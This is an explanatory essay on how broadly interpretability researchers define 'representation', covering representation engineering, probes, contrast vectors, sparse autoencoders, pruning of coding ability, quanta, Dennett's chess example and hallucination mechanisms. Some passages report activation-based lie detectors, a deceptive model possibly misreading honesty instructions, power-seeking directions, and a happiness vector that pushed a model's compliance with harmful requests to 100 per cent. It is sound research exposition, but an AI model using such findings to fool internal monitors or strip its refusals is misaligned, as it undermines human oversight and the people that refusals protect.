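# How broadly "representation" should be defined in interpretability, from coding ability to a single historical fact

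## What interpretability researchers call a representation

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Much recent work concerns large language models, the networks behind chatbots, which write text by predicting one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Researchers often explain what such a model does in terms of its representations, which are internal states that stand for something, as a line on a map stands for a road.

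Researchers use the word "representation" for both broad and narrow things. Hallucination, a language model's tendency to state invented things as fact, can occur in any subject the model writes about, while the claim that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris concerns one building. Researchers have treated both as things that a network represents and that an experimenter can find and change. A useful name for the breadth of what a representation stands for is its "grain". The field has no accepted rule about how broad or narrow that may be.

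Both examples appear in *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023), the paper that gave this line of work its name. It describes a method for finding patterns of activity that accompany a chosen trait and altering them to change what the model does. Zou, Phan and colleagues applied the method to honesty and hallucination, utility, power-seeking, probability and risk, emotion, harmlessness, social bias, the editing of a fact, and the memorisation of famous texts. They took their outlook from cognitive neuroscience, where one tradition explains thought by connections between individual neurons and a rival tradition by patterns of activity across whole populations of neurons. They place mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer networks into neurons and circuits, in the first tradition. Their own method follows the second and works from the top down. The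 researcher first names a trait, and so decides how broad or specific it will be, then looks for activity that goes with it, leaving the low-level machinery aside.

A later survey of more than 130 papers, *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025), allows a target concept to be "any human-understandable feature like behaviors, tasks, entities, pieces of knowledge, or personality traits". This definition requires that people can understand the concept but doesn't limit its size. Another survey, *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), describes representation engineering as the "global identification of high-level concepts", which fits a broad concept such as honesty better than a single fact such as a tower's address.

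Wehner and colleagues also counted the papers that had tried to steer each type of concept, which means intervening on a model's internals to make the model show more or less of that concept.

| Type of concept | Examples | Papers with success | Papers with failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-level behaviour | honesty, harmfulness | 56 | 8 |
| Tasks | reasoning, classification | 11 | 4 |
| Language and style | sentiment, genre | 10 | 0 |
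| Knowledge and beliefs | facts, the current year | 9 | 1 |
| Content | talk of weddings | 8 | 0 |
| Values and goals | ethical theories | 7 | 1 |
| Grammar | verb conjugation, gender of nouns | 6 | 0 |

Behaviours make up just over half of the entries. The survey's definition includes entities, but they have no row of their own. The success rates may be too high because, as Wehner and colleagues warn, experiments that fail to control a concept are less likely to be published.

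### Concepts and functions

A network's weights are numbers that training adjusts and that then stay fixed for every input. Its activations are the numbers it computes while processing a particular input, and they change from token to token. A language model has many layers, and at each layer the activations for one token form a list of thousands of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A direction is a vector in that space, and researchers use how far an activation extends along it to measure how strongly a concept is present. Most of the field assumes that concepts correspond to directions, though there are known exceptions. For example, Wehner and colleagues cite a finding that some models arrange the days of the week in a circle.

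Zou and colleagues divide what they look for into concepts and functions. Concepts include truthfulness, utility, probability, morality and emotion. To find a concept, they try to draw out what the model can state about it. They ask the model to consider the amount of, say, truthfulness in a passage, and record the activations at the last token before it answers. Functions are processes the model carries out, such as lying, power-seeking or following instructions. To find a function, they give the model two versions of a task, one that calls for the behaviour and one that does not, and record the activations at every token of the response, because the model has to keep performing the function as it writes.

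Researchers studying a trait such as morality or power may want to track either how a model judges a described situation or how the model itself is inclined to act. Zou and colleagues used vectors from concept prompts to monitor the model's judgements of scenarios, but function prompts worked better for tracking whether the model was inclined to act immorally or seek power.

Hallucination and the Eiffel Tower do not fit the scheme well. For hallucination, Zou and colleagues used a vector extracted for honesty rather than a separate one. They reversed the sign of its scores and summed them over the middle 20 layers of the model to make a lie detector. The detector responded to deliberate falsehoods, hallucinations and misleading statements, but also when the model merely discussed the consequences of lying. A similar indicator for immorality responded to the words "use the gun" in a sentence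 in which the model declined to use one. It is unclear what these detectors track, though it is something close to their targets.

To study a single fact, the experimenters had LLaMA-2-Chat-13B, an open-weight chat model from Meta, write sentences about the Eiffel Tower being in Paris. They replaced "Paris" with "Rome", extracted a vector from the contrast between the two versions, and added it to the model's activations. The model then placed the tower in Rome but still placed the Louvre in Paris. The Louvre answer is evidence against the crudest explanation, that the vector pushes every mention of Paris towards Rome. But the evidence consists of sample answers, and a vector made by swapping two city names could represent a whole claim about the tower or only a change of city that applies when the tower is the subject.

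### Vehicles and contents

Defining "representation" is difficult partly because interpretability researchers use one word both for parts of a network and for what those parts detect. In *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* (2024), the philosopher Iwan Williams traced this habit through the word "feature", which the researchers often use where a philosopher would speak of representation. In a well-known 2020 paper on circuits in image classifiers, Olah and colleagues write that "features are connected by weights", meaning parts of the network. They also describe neurons "dedicated to recognizing dog related features, including heads", where the features are parts of the dog. Elhage and colleagues (2022) mostly use "feature" for properties of an image, such as the colour red or a left-facing curve, but they also call curve detectors a feature, and those are parts of the network.

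Philosophers distinguish a representation's vehicle from its content. The vehicle is the part or state of the network that does the representing, such as a neuron or a direction in its activations. The content is what the vehicle stands for. On a map, the ink is the vehicle and the territory is the content. Williams recommends the distinction because it separates research on what a model represents, such as whether it represents dogs or just fluffy things, from research on which parts of the network represent it, and whether those are single neurons or directions across many.

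The grain of a representation is how broad or narrow its content is. A direction is the same kind of vehicle whether it represents honesty in general or the location of one tower, and nothing in the mathematics of a direction limits how much it can represent. A very narrow content might also depend on activity scattered over many layers. Showing that a vehicle is small, or that it is a single vector, therefore doesn't show how broad its content is.

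Representations also differ in the kind of content they have. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) list objects, properties, categories, relations and propositions. A proposition is a claim that can be true or false, such as that the Battle of Hastings was fought in 1066. They follow the philosopher David Chalmers in objecting that general talk of features hides the difference between representing Paris and representing the claim that Paris is the capital of France. How a network might build the second representation from the first is an open question. They add that a system can relate to the same proposition in different ways, for example by believing that the house is on fire or by intending to make that true.

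Behavioural traits such as honesty fit the definition poorly, because both statements of it make content something outside the model, and a model's own honesty is not outside it. An "honesty vector" might stand for the truth of the sentence the model is writing or the instruction it has just received, among other things. Wehner and colleagues raise the second possibility. An experimenter who tells a model to be honest or dishonest hopes to activate something like "I will be honest", but in a deceptive model the instruction might instead activate "the human wants me to be honest". The vector might also stand for nothing and just be part of what makes the model behave honestly. Philosophers call a standing tendency or capacity like this a disposition. For example, a wine glass is disposed to break when dropped, but nothing inside it stands for breaking.

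Machine learning researchers also often use "representation" more loosely, for any pattern of activations inside a network, whether or not it has a definite content. Williams and colleagues instead use a narrower definition, on which a representation has the function of carrying information about something else and thereby guiding behaviour. The puzzles about hallucination and the Eiffel Tower don't arise on the looser usage, because any pattern of activations counts as a representation.

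### The tools, with a worked example

Researchers find and test representations with a handful of techniques.

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to detect a property of the input from a network's activations. They collect activations for inputs with and without the property, label them, and fit a rule, usually linear, that separates the two groups. If the rule also works on new inputs, the activations contain information about the property, though the network may not use it.

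A contrast vector is the difference between a network's average activations under two conditions. Zou and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for the difference in activations between two prompts around the same input, which they recompute for each new input. They use "reading vector" for a fixed direction that they extract only once. They usually obtain it by subtracting activations in pairs and applying principal component analysis, which finds the axis along which the differences vary most. Between 5 and 128 examples are typically enough. Wehner and colleagues later found that the plain difference between averages performed best in six of seven papers that compared ways of calculating the vector.

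Researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network, to reconstruct a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. They label each dictionary entry, called a latent, after examining the inputs on which it is most active, so they don't need to name a trait before training. They set the dictionary's size in advance, which affects how fine-grained the latents are. On AxBench, a benchmark of several hundred concrete topics, SAEs did worse than simple class averages at detecting and steering a topic, though better than probes.

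Steering means adding a vector to the activations while the model runs. Ablation means removing or zeroing a component, such as the part of an activation that lies along some direction, to see what the model can no longer do.

An imaginary network with only three activations shows how the arithmetic goes. Over many inputs that have some trait, the average activations are (2, 1, 0). Over inputs that lack it, they are (0, 1, 1). The contrast vector is

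d = (2, 1, 0) − (0, 1, 1) = (2, 0, −1).

The first activation rises with the trait, the third falls, and the second makes no difference. Now a new input produces the activations a = (1, 4, 0). To score it, multiply the matching entries of a and d and add up the results, an operation known as the dot product:

a · d = (1 × 2) + (4 × 0) + (0 × −1) = 2.

The same calculation gives a score of 4 for the average with the trait and −1 for the average without it. The midpoint is 1.5, so the new input, which scores 2, falls just on the side of the trait. Dividing its score by the length of d (√5, or about 2.24) shows that a extends about 0.89 along the direction. The second activation is by far the largest of the three, but it affects neither the score nor the distance.

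Steering towards the trait means adding d to the activations, which gives (3, 4, −1) and raises the score from 2 to 7. Ablating the direction means subtracting the part of a that lies along d. That part is d times the score divided by the squared length of d, or 2/5 of d, and subtracting it leaves (0.2, 4, 0.4), which has a score of zero. In a real model the vectors have thousands of entries, and the experimenter multiplies d by a coefficient to set the strength, but the operations are the same.

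### What a contrast vector leaves open

Subtracting one set's average activations from another's gives a vector for any two sets of inputs. An experimenter could, for example, contrast prompts that mention either a battle or a bicycle with prompts that mention neither. The vector would almost certainly be nonzero, because with real data the two averages practically never match in every coordinate. Obtaining a vector for a trait is therefore no evidence that the network represents that trait as a single unit.

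Accurate classification does not establish what a vector represents either. With more dimensions than examples, a linear rule can nearly always separate the examples however they are labeled, so a fair test needs inputs that were not used in the fitting. Even accuracy on those inputs can mislead. Suppose that in the three-activation network politeness raises the first activation by 2, and formality, through a separate mechanism, lowers the third by 1. If every example with the trait is both polite and formal and every example without it is neither, the contrast vector is again (2, 0, −1), identical to the vector for a single trait. It will also classify new examples from the same source well, because politeness and formality will still occur together. Wehner and colleagues count this inability to separate correlated concepts among the main weaknesses of current methods. It is just as easy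 to make the opposite error and infer too specific a concept. A contrast between polite and rude letters to a bank returns a vector even if the network has only a general unit for politeness and none specific to banks.

Zou and colleagues know that reading a trait off the activations is weak evidence, and they recommend four kinds of experiment. For correlation, researchers test whether the direction predicts the trait. For manipulation, they strengthen or suppress the direction and watch the output. For termination, they remove the direction and measure what the model loses. For recovery, they remove the trait altogether, then put the direction back to see whether performance returns.

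These can disagree, as their test of utility shows. They gave LLaMA-2-Chat-13B pairs of scenarios, one more pleasant or beneficial than the other, and compared several ways of finding a utility direction. Logistic regression, a standard probe, predicted the better scenario most accurately, but strengthening or suppressing its direction barely changed the model's behaviour. A direction from the difference between two prompts predicted and steered well, but removing it caused no noticeable drop in accuracy. The difference between class averages performed best across their three tests. The methods therefore produced several vectors for one trait in one model, with different causal effects, and only some of these vectors are good candidates for the state that the model uses.

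Such experiments help show whether a direction matters to the network, but are much less useful for showing whether it is one thing. For that, Zou and colleagues rely mostly on transfer from one setting to another. They extracted a direction for bias from examples about race alone and found that subtracting it also reduced biased assumptions about gender and occupation. They infer from this that the model has a more unified representation of bias. They also extracted two directions for memorised text, one from famous quotations and one from the opening lines of famous books. A LLaMA-2 model completed 89.3 per cent of a set of well-known quotations word for word. Steering against the quotation direction lowered this to 47.6 per cent, and steering against the book direction lowered it to 37.9 per cent, while random vectors left it above 85 per cent. The two directions evidently share something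 that is not specific to quotations.

But transfer also occurs in cases where researchers don't infer a single representation. When Zou and colleagues added a happiness vector to LLaMA-2-Chat-13B, its rate of compliance with harmful requests rose from 0 to 100 per cent. They discuss a link between mood and compliance, and Wehner and colleagues cite the result as a failure to isolate one concept from another, but neither group concludes that happiness and compliance are a single representation. The bias result has the same form: a vector from one domain changes behaviour in a second. The difference is that race and gender bias already share a name in English, and the network might not divide things the way the experimenter's vocabulary does.

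Their case for a "consistent internal concept of truthfulness" has a similar gap. Directions from three sets of examples averaged 56.8, 60.6 and 60.7 per cent on TruthfulQA, a test of questions that invite common misconceptions, compared with 32.3 per cent for the models' ordinary answers. A single underlying concept would be expected to produce similar scores, but three distinct directions could also produce them.

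There is also evidence of too many units. Wehner and colleagues report that Mack and Turner found 200 independent vectors that a model appeared to use to represent that a request is harmless. The method may be at fault, the assumption that the representation is a single direction may be wrong, or the model may really represent the same thing many times. In any of these cases, a vector that steers successfully is not necessarily *the* vector for its concept.

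### Two questions about one word

Disputes over how broadly to use "representation" mix two questions that need different evidence. The first is what makes an internal state a representation at all, rather than a mere correlate of some property or one part of the mechanism behind a disposition. Experiments on how the network uses the state help answer it, as does a philosophical account of which uses count. The second is what makes something one representation, rather than several that happen to occur together or a fragment of something larger. The relevant evidence is whether the supposed parts can vary separately, and whether a narrower or broader unit would explain the network's behaviour equally well. Williams and colleagues doubt that the second question always has a single answer, since biologists study cells, organs and whole organisms without assuming that only one of these is the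 real level.

Answering either question may not settle the other. The utility direction whose removal makes LLaMA-2 worse at comparing scenarios may represent how good a situation is and still be the sum of separate directions for pleasure and safety. A neuron that takes the same value on every input is one component of a network, but it carries no information.

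## Coding ability: whether a skill is something a network represents

To write a working program, a language model has to track variable names, close brackets in the right order, choose an algorithm and anticipate what each line will do. But researchers often treat coding as a single ability and ask where it is in the network. If coding had its own part of the network, deleting that part would leave a model that could still write good English but could no longer program.

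### Removing code from a model

In *Dissecting Language Models*, Pochinkov and Schoots (2024) tried to do this with what they call selective pruning. They scored each neuron by how much more active it was on computer code than on ordinary text, deleted the neurons with the highest scores, and measured what the model lost.

Most neurons have activations near zero on most inputs, so Pochinkov and Schoots assumed that a neuron matters to a set of texts when its activations there depart from zero. They tried four measures of this, and the most reliable was the average size of the activation, ignoring its sign. A neuron's score is then a ratio:

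score = importance for code / (importance for general text + ε)

where ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. A neuron whose activations average 0.6 on code and 0.2 on other text scores about 3. One that averages 5 on both scores about 1 and survives much longer, even though the model may depend on it more when writing code. The method finds neurons that are special to code, which may not be the ones that coding needs most.

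They applied it to OPT and Galactica from Meta, Pythia from the research group EleutherAI, and RoBERTa, an older model that fills in missing words. The largest had almost 7 billion parameters. The code came from GitHub, and the general text came from the Pile, a large mixed collection, without the portion labelled as GitHub. At each step they deleted 2 per cent of the neurons in the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, and then recalculated the scores, because other parts of a network sometimes compensate for a deleted part. They measured ability by how often the model predicted the right token.

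In the largest OPT model, cutting accuracy on code by about 80 per cent also reduced accuracy on general text by about 20 per cent. A milder cut reduced accuracy on code by about 35 per cent and on general text by 5 per cent. The next table shows the largest gap between the two losses in smaller models, in percentage points. It also covers neurons in the attention layers, which move information between tokens.

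| Model | Deleting feed-forward neurons | Deleting attention neurons |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 59.6 | 28.4 |
| Galactica-1.3B | 52.4 | 41.7 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 46.2 | 46.6 |
| RoBERTa-355M | 58.3 | 41.5 |

So the models have neurons that matter more for code than for other text. But performance fell fairly smoothly as more neurons were deleted, whereas deleting a compact coding module would have caused a sudden collapse. Python was also harder to separate from other programming languages than code was from general text, which suggests that the languages share much of their machinery.

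It is less clear what the models lost. Files on GitHub have a distinctive format, with indentation, brackets and comments, and a model that could no longer handle it would predict them badly even if it kept the rest of its programming knowledge. Pochinkov and Schoots raise this possibility but do not resolve it. They also did not test how quickly a pruned model could relearn code, which would help show whether the knowledge was gone or only harder to use.

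### Whether the skill has a location

A later experiment had the opposite goal of keeping one skill and discarding the rest. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) took Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, and estimated how much deleting each neuron would change its error on Python files. They then deleted the neurons that seemed to matter least. The error rose quickly even when they deleted few neurons, but a little further training on Python brought it back down. After that training, models that had lost neurons at random did about as well as models that had lost the ones scored least important. They concluded that the model did not seem to have separate sets of "Python" and "non-Python" neurons, or at least none that they could find by scoring neurons this way.

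This qualifies the earlier result but doesn't overturn it. Pochinkov and Schoots measured the damage straight after deletion, which shows what the intact model was relying on. Michaud and colleagues let the network repair itself first, which tested whether particular neurons hold something that the rest can't quickly rebuild. Their score also ignored general text, so a neuron needed for every kind of text would count as important for Python, and they did not measure what the pruned models could still do outside Python. A model can have neurons that specialise in code, as the first experiment found, and still be able to recover the skill from other neurons.

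Training also affects how separable skills are. Code was easier to separate from general text in OPT, Galactica and RoBERTa, which were trained with dropout (randomly switching off neurons during training), than in Pythia, which was trained without it. Pochinkov and Schoots had expected the reverse, because dropout should encourage a network to keep spare copies of what it learns.

Michaud and colleagues found something similar in small networks trained on an artificial task. Each network receives a string of ones and zeros and outputs whether a selected group of digits contains an odd or even number of ones. Some problems combine several simpler ones, and the networks learned two unrelated families of these problems. When the researchers pruned a network as much as they could while preserving one family, it often kept some ability to solve the other, though this varied with the random starting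 weights. They then trained the network further on the family they wanted to keep, with a penalty that pushes all of a neuron's weights towards zero together. This let them prune more, and the ability to solve the other family did not return. The same penalty made Llama more tolerant of pruning but slightly reduced its accuracy.

Other researchers have looked for neurons specific to single programming languages. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) reports such neurons in Llama 3.1 for most of the languages studied, but not for Java or C#, which the model processes much as it does other languages. *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* (2025) scores how specialised each neuron is, labels the top 1 per cent as language-specific, and then sets those neurons to zero to test whether performance drops only in the target language. The second step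 matters more, because some neurons will be in the top 1 per cent whether or not they are specific to one language.

Locating coding ability in a network does not show that the ability is a representation. If engineers trained a network so that all its programming machinery sat in one block of neurons, the skill would have a location, as digestion has a location in the body, but the block might not stand for anything.

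### Coding as many small skills

A broad skill might also be a collection of narrow ones that people group under one name. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that nearly everything a language model learns is made up of smaller units in this way, which it calls quanta. A quantum is an indivisible computational module that retrieves a fact, carries out an algorithm or supplies some other basic skill, and the model either has it or lacks it.

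They wanted to explain why a model's average error falls smoothly as the model grows, even though some abilities appear suddenly. Suppose that models learn the most frequently useful quanta first, and that the chance of a random token needing the kth quantum is proportional to k^−(α+1), for some positive number α. Suppose also that the error on a token is a if the model has the quantum it needs and b if it doesn't. A model with the first n quanta then has an average error of a, plus (b − a) times the chance that a token needs one of the others. Adding up those chances from n + 1 onwards gives approximately

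average error − a ∝ n^−α.

Each quantum is learned all at once, but there are so many that the total error falls smoothly. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, the error falls with model size at the same rate as it falls with the number of quanta learned. For most of the Pythia models, the exponent α was about 0.083, so doubling a model's size removes only about 6 per cent of the remaining avoidable error.

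Michaud and colleagues used gradients to find quanta in a real model. A token's gradient lists, for each weight in the network, how the error on that token would change if that weight changed slightly. If the model uses the same module to predict two tokens, their gradients should be large for the same weights and point in similar directions. The researchers computed gradients for 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently and correctly, measured the angle between each pair of gradients, and used a standard clustering algorithm to sort the tokens into 400 groups.

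Many, but not all, of the groups made sense, and the skills they captured were far narrower than coding. Most consisted of cases where the model predicted the same token, usually for the same reason. Some followed a more abstract rule. In one group, the model was continuing a sequence of numbers in every case, though the predicted token varied.

On this picture, the network might have one module for closing a bracket, another for repeating a variable name and another for indenting after a colon, but no separate module for coding. That would fit the pruning results quite well. Deleting code-heavy neurons would remove small skills a few at a time, and performance on general text would drop too, because general text also needs brackets and repeated names. But a single skill spread over many neurons would also decline gradually, so the pruning results are compatible with both accounts.

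The case for quanta is also tentative. Michaud and colleagues had to choose how many groups the algorithm would make, and no number was obviously right. Their theory predicts that group sizes fall from largest to smallest with an exponent of about −1.08. They measured −1.24 but put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, which makes this a weak test. They call the assumption that everything a model learns is discrete probably their riskiest. Predictions of most tokens improved at several model sizes rather than at just one. They attribute this to most tokens drawing on several quanta, but a simpler explanation is that learning is gradual. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) keeps the quanta but has networks learn them gradually and in parallel.

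The 2023 model also treats quanta as independent, but some skills depend on others. In the later work on odd and even digits, 27 of 40 networks learned a problem that merged four simpler ones when the training data also included the simpler ones, and none of the 40 learned it when trained on the merged problem alone. Programming plausibly has layers like this. If so, coding would be more than an unordered list of small skills, though it still wouldn't have to be one unit.

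Even if the model is right, a quantum is a unit of skill, and the definition doesn't require it to stand for anything. So splitting coding into smaller skills doesn't show that any of them is a representation.

### Representing something about code

The work of programming provides clearer examples of representation. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the middle layer of Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. One latent in a dictionary of about a million responds to errors in code.

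Templeton and colleagues first noticed the latent when it became active at a misspelling in a short Python function, which was supposed to add two numbers called "left" and "right" but had "rihgt" in its last line. The latent also responded to the same mistake in C and in Scheme, a language that looks very different, so it isn't specific to Python. It did not respond to "rihgt" in an English request for directions, which suggests that it isn't a general detector of misspellings. It also responded to errors that involve no misspelling, such as dividing by zero, adding a string to an integer, or asserting that 1 equals 2. Templeton and colleagues concluded that it represents a broad variety of errors in code, though they suspect that many other latents represent particular kinds of error.

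They then fixed the latent at chosen values while the model ran. When they set it to three times its normal maximum on a correct program, the model continued with an invented error message. When they set it to a large negative value on the faulty program, the model output 3, which the program would have returned without the misspelling. When they also changed the prompt slightly to invite another line of code, the model rewrote the function correctly at the same negative setting, though this result depended on the prompt's exact wording.

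The latent is a good candidate for a representation of something about the code, which the model uses in programming, but it isn't the ability to program. Turning the latent down led the model to correct the function, but also to wrongly predict 3 for a program that would have crashed. Greater programming skill would explain only the correction. A representation of "there is an error in this code" would explain both, since turning it down makes the model continue as if the code were sound. Templeton and colleagues make a similar distinction for dishonesty when they warn that knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things.

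### Dennett's chess program

The philosopher Daniel Dennett illustrated this kind of gap in the 1970s with an example from computer chess. The designer of one program had complained to him that a rival program thinks it should get its queen out early. The remark is useful to an opponent because it predicts how the program will play. But nothing in the program corresponds to the claim that the queen should come out early. The program explicitly represents many other things, and the habit, a disposition in the terms introduced earlier, results from how they work together.

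Lewis Smith, a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, applied the same distinction to neural networks in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, as part of a wider objection to explaining networks entirely by their features. He draws on a later essay by Dennett, *Styles of Mental Representation*, and uses chess examples other than the queen. In Dennett's terms, a system represents something explicitly if some working part of it codes for that thing, as a cell in a spreadsheet codes for a price. It represents something tacitly if it has the right complex dispositions and these do not break down further into rules or statements that it stores.

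One of Smith's examples is how a chess player, human or machine, knows how a knight moves. The player probably has an internal picture of the board, but still has to choose a legal move on it, which is much the same problem as choosing one on the real board. If every step required another explicit representation, the explanation would never end, so at some point the system has to act correctly without consulting a rule. A network might look up a stored rule for knights, or it might have circuits and heuristics that produce legal knight moves without storing a rule anywhere.

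The regress argument shows that some competence must be tacit, but not which. A network could store an explicit rule for knights and apply it tacitly.

Smith's other case is AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, which chooses moves partly by searching through possible continuations. Suppose it chooses one move over another because a very deep search gave better results. Some variable in the program presumably records the choice, but Smith notes that such a variable represents the decision and not the reasons for it. Perhaps nothing short of the whole system records those reasons.

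### Turning a skill up or down

An interpretability researcher might reply that coding would become explicit if someone found a single direction that controlled it. If adding a vector to a model's activations raised the share of programming problems it solved from 40 to 60 per cent, and subtracting the vector lowered the share to 10, it would be natural to call this the model's coding vector.

Dennett's chess program shows why that inference fails. Suppose the program rates positions partly by how many squares its pieces can reach, and one stored number sets how much this counts. A queen in the open can reach many squares, so raising the number brings the queen out earlier, and lowering it keeps the queen back. The number completely controls this habit, but it stands for the value of mobility, so the control doesn't show that the program contains a policy about queens.

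Like the honesty vector discussed earlier, a coding vector might represent something other than the skill, or nothing at all. For example, it might represent that the surrounding code is of professional quality, and the model would then continue with code of similar quality. Either way, the vector adjusts a disposition that consists mostly of mechanisms elsewhere in the network. Lowering coding performance is even weaker evidence that the network represents the skill, because almost any damage to a network makes it worse at programming.

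A researcher could separate these possibilities by checking when the direction is active without intervention and what else changes when someone steers with it. Tests like these are why the code-error latent seems to represent errors. If they also found a direction that tracked how well the model programs, and that direction helped determine whether the model attempted a task or requested help, it would represent coding ability. The representation would still be separate from the ability, just as a manager who can't program may judge her staff's programming accurately and a good programmer may not know how good he is.

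### The case for calling the skill a representation

There is still a reasonable case for the broader usage. Dennett calls tacit representation a kind of representation, and Smith thinks reserving the word for the explicit kind is a little too restrictive. A model that writes correct Python has a great deal of information about Python somewhere in its weights. If the rules of the language had been different, training would have produced different weights, and the model uses this information whenever it programs. That comes close to meeting Williams and colleagues' narrower definition.

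But the argument supports a different conclusion from the intended one. The weights carry information about Python, so their content would be the rules and conventions of a programming language, not the skill of using it. Also, if a network tacitly represents whatever it can do competently, saying that it represents coding adds nothing to saying that it can code. The claim about the code-error latent does add something, because it identifies a state present on some inputs and absent on others, and predicts what will happen when an experimenter changes that state.

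A stronger argument comes from another latent that Templeton and colleagues found in Claude 3 Sonnet. It responds to the names of functions that add numbers. If a program defines a function called "bar", the latent is active when "bar" appears if the function adds its inputs, but not if it multiplies them. It also responds when "bar" only calls another function that does the adding. When the experimenters forced the latent on for a program that multiplied 1 by 2, the model gave the answer 3 and explained that the function returned a sum. Templeton and colleagues suggest that the latent represents the function of addition as the model performs it. If so, a single state both represents a procedure and triggers it, and at least one small skill is explicitly represented in the network.

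The experiment also fits a more modest reading, in which the latent represents only the fact that this function adds, and the model does the arithmetic by other means. Both readings predict the answer 3. One way to distinguish them would be to check whether the latent is active when the model adds two numbers in an ordinary sentence without code. Even if the latent represents addition itself, addition is a single well-defined operation with inputs and an output, unlike programming as a whole.

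## Hallucination: one internal state or several

When a language model generates a made-up court case or date of birth, researchers may look inside it for a representation of hallucination, a phrase that can mean three things. The first is a concept of made-up content, which is active when the model processes a false or unsupported statement, whoever wrote it. The second is a signal that the model lacks the information to answer a question. The third is a state that causes the model to make up an answer when it could have declined.

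These can occur separately in people. A historian can recognise a forged diary without having forged it, and a student who realises that he doesn't know an answer can leave a blank or bluff. In a network, they should leave different evidence. A concept of made-up content should respond to other writers' inventions as well as the model's own. A signal of not knowing should be present before the model starts its answer. If an experimenter turns a control up or down, the model should fabricate more or less often.

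Researchers also disagree about what counts as a hallucination. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) cite a count of 31 frameworks for defining it, and use the word for any error a model makes, including a wrong answer in arithmetic. Others reserve it for invented facts.

### Recognising made-up content

Duan, Yang and Tam (2024), in *Do LLMs Know about Hallucination?*, found that the activations of Meta's LLaMA models differ depending on whether the models are processing a genuine or a fabricated answer. *Grounding Probes* (2026) describes probes trained on the activations of an "observer" model as it reads text written by other models. The training examples come from RAGTruth, a collection of model-written answers in which annotators marked statements that the source documents did not support. The probes scored between 0.837 and 0.943 on question-answering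 examples from a different collection, HaluEval. HaluEval is a more informative test than new examples from RAGTruth, because a probe could score well on those by learning the annotators' conventions.

*Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) reports a similar result for trivia questions. Its detectors worked on answers from a different model, even one from another family, and the size of the model reading the answer mattered more than whether it had written that answer. That makes sense if the activations depend on what the reading model has learned about the subject. A larger model has learned more facts, so more false answers will conflict with them. Gaps in what the other model learned can't explain the result, because the reading model has no access to that model's activations.

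States like these are reasonable candidates for representations because their content is a property of a text rather than a tendency of the model. That property might be that a statement is false or that the source doesn't support it. These are different, since a summary can include a true statement that its source lacks. A model that recognises fabrications when it reads them may still produce them when it writes.

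### Not knowing the answer

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for a signal that comes before the answer. They tested Google's open-weight model Gemma 2 on facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They dropped the cases in between. They then used sparse autoencoders to examine the activations at the last token of each name.

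They gave each latent a separation score, which for a marker of unknown entities is the share of unknown entities on which the latent is active minus the share of known ones. They selected the latent whose lowest score across the four types of entity was highest, then did the same for known entities. The known-entity latent was active at LeBron James, "Yellow Submarine" and *12 Angry Men*, and the unknown-entity latent was active at an invented player called Wilson Brown, "Turquoise Submarine" and *20 Angry Men*.

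This procedure favours general latents, since one that worked perfectly for songs but not for cities would not be selected. The results show that the network has general markers of familiarity, but they don't rule out specialised ones. In fact, earlier layers had more specialised latents, while the most general ones were in the middle layers.

Ferrando and colleagues then steered the chat version of the model on 100 questions about unknown entities. In the 2-billion-parameter version, adding the unknown-entity direction made the model refuse almost every question, and removing that direction from the model's weights made refusals much rarer. Adding the known-entity direction reduced refusals only slightly, but it made the model invent an answer about Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in two larger models. The steering vectors were also large, about twice as long as the activations they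 were added to.

The directions also affected how the model retrieved facts. Some attention heads move facts about an entity from its name to the position where the answer begins. Adding the unknown-entity direction weakened these heads' attention to the name, and adding the known-entity direction strengthened it. So the model uses these states, and they are good candidates for representing whether a name is familiar. Representing familiarity is different from representing hallucination, though, because a model that registers a name as unfamiliar can decline to answer.

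In the 2025 paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic described a fuller mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models. They trained a second network to imitate the model's feed-forward layers using units that are easier to interpret. They traced which units raised or lowered the activity of others on a given prompt, then checked the resulting diagrams by intervening on the original model.

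By default, units that promote a refusal become active when a user asks the model a question, whatever the question is about. If the question names someone familiar, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, units for known entities also become active and suppress the refusal units. Other parts of the network retrieve the fact, and the model answers "basketball". If the name is unfamiliar, the known-entity units stay inactive, the refusal units stay active, and the model declines to answer. When the researchers artificially switched on the known-entity units for an invented person called Michael Batkin, the model answered that he played chess.

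A half-familiar name can produce the same kind of error without any intervention. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper on image classification that he did not write. The researchers suggest that his name was familiar enough to suppress the default, so the model gave a plausible title even though it could not recall one of his papers.

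An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the push towards declining is 10 minus twice the familiarity of the name, and the model declines if the result is above 4. Jordan's familiarity is 5, so the push is 0, and the model answers correctly because it also has the fact. Batkin's familiarity is 0, so the push is 10 and the model declines. Karpathy's familiarity is 4, so the push is 2 and the model answers, but nothing in the calculation checks whether it can recall a paper. The mechanism treats familiarity with a name as evidence that the model knows a particular fact about the person, but here the model doesn't know it.

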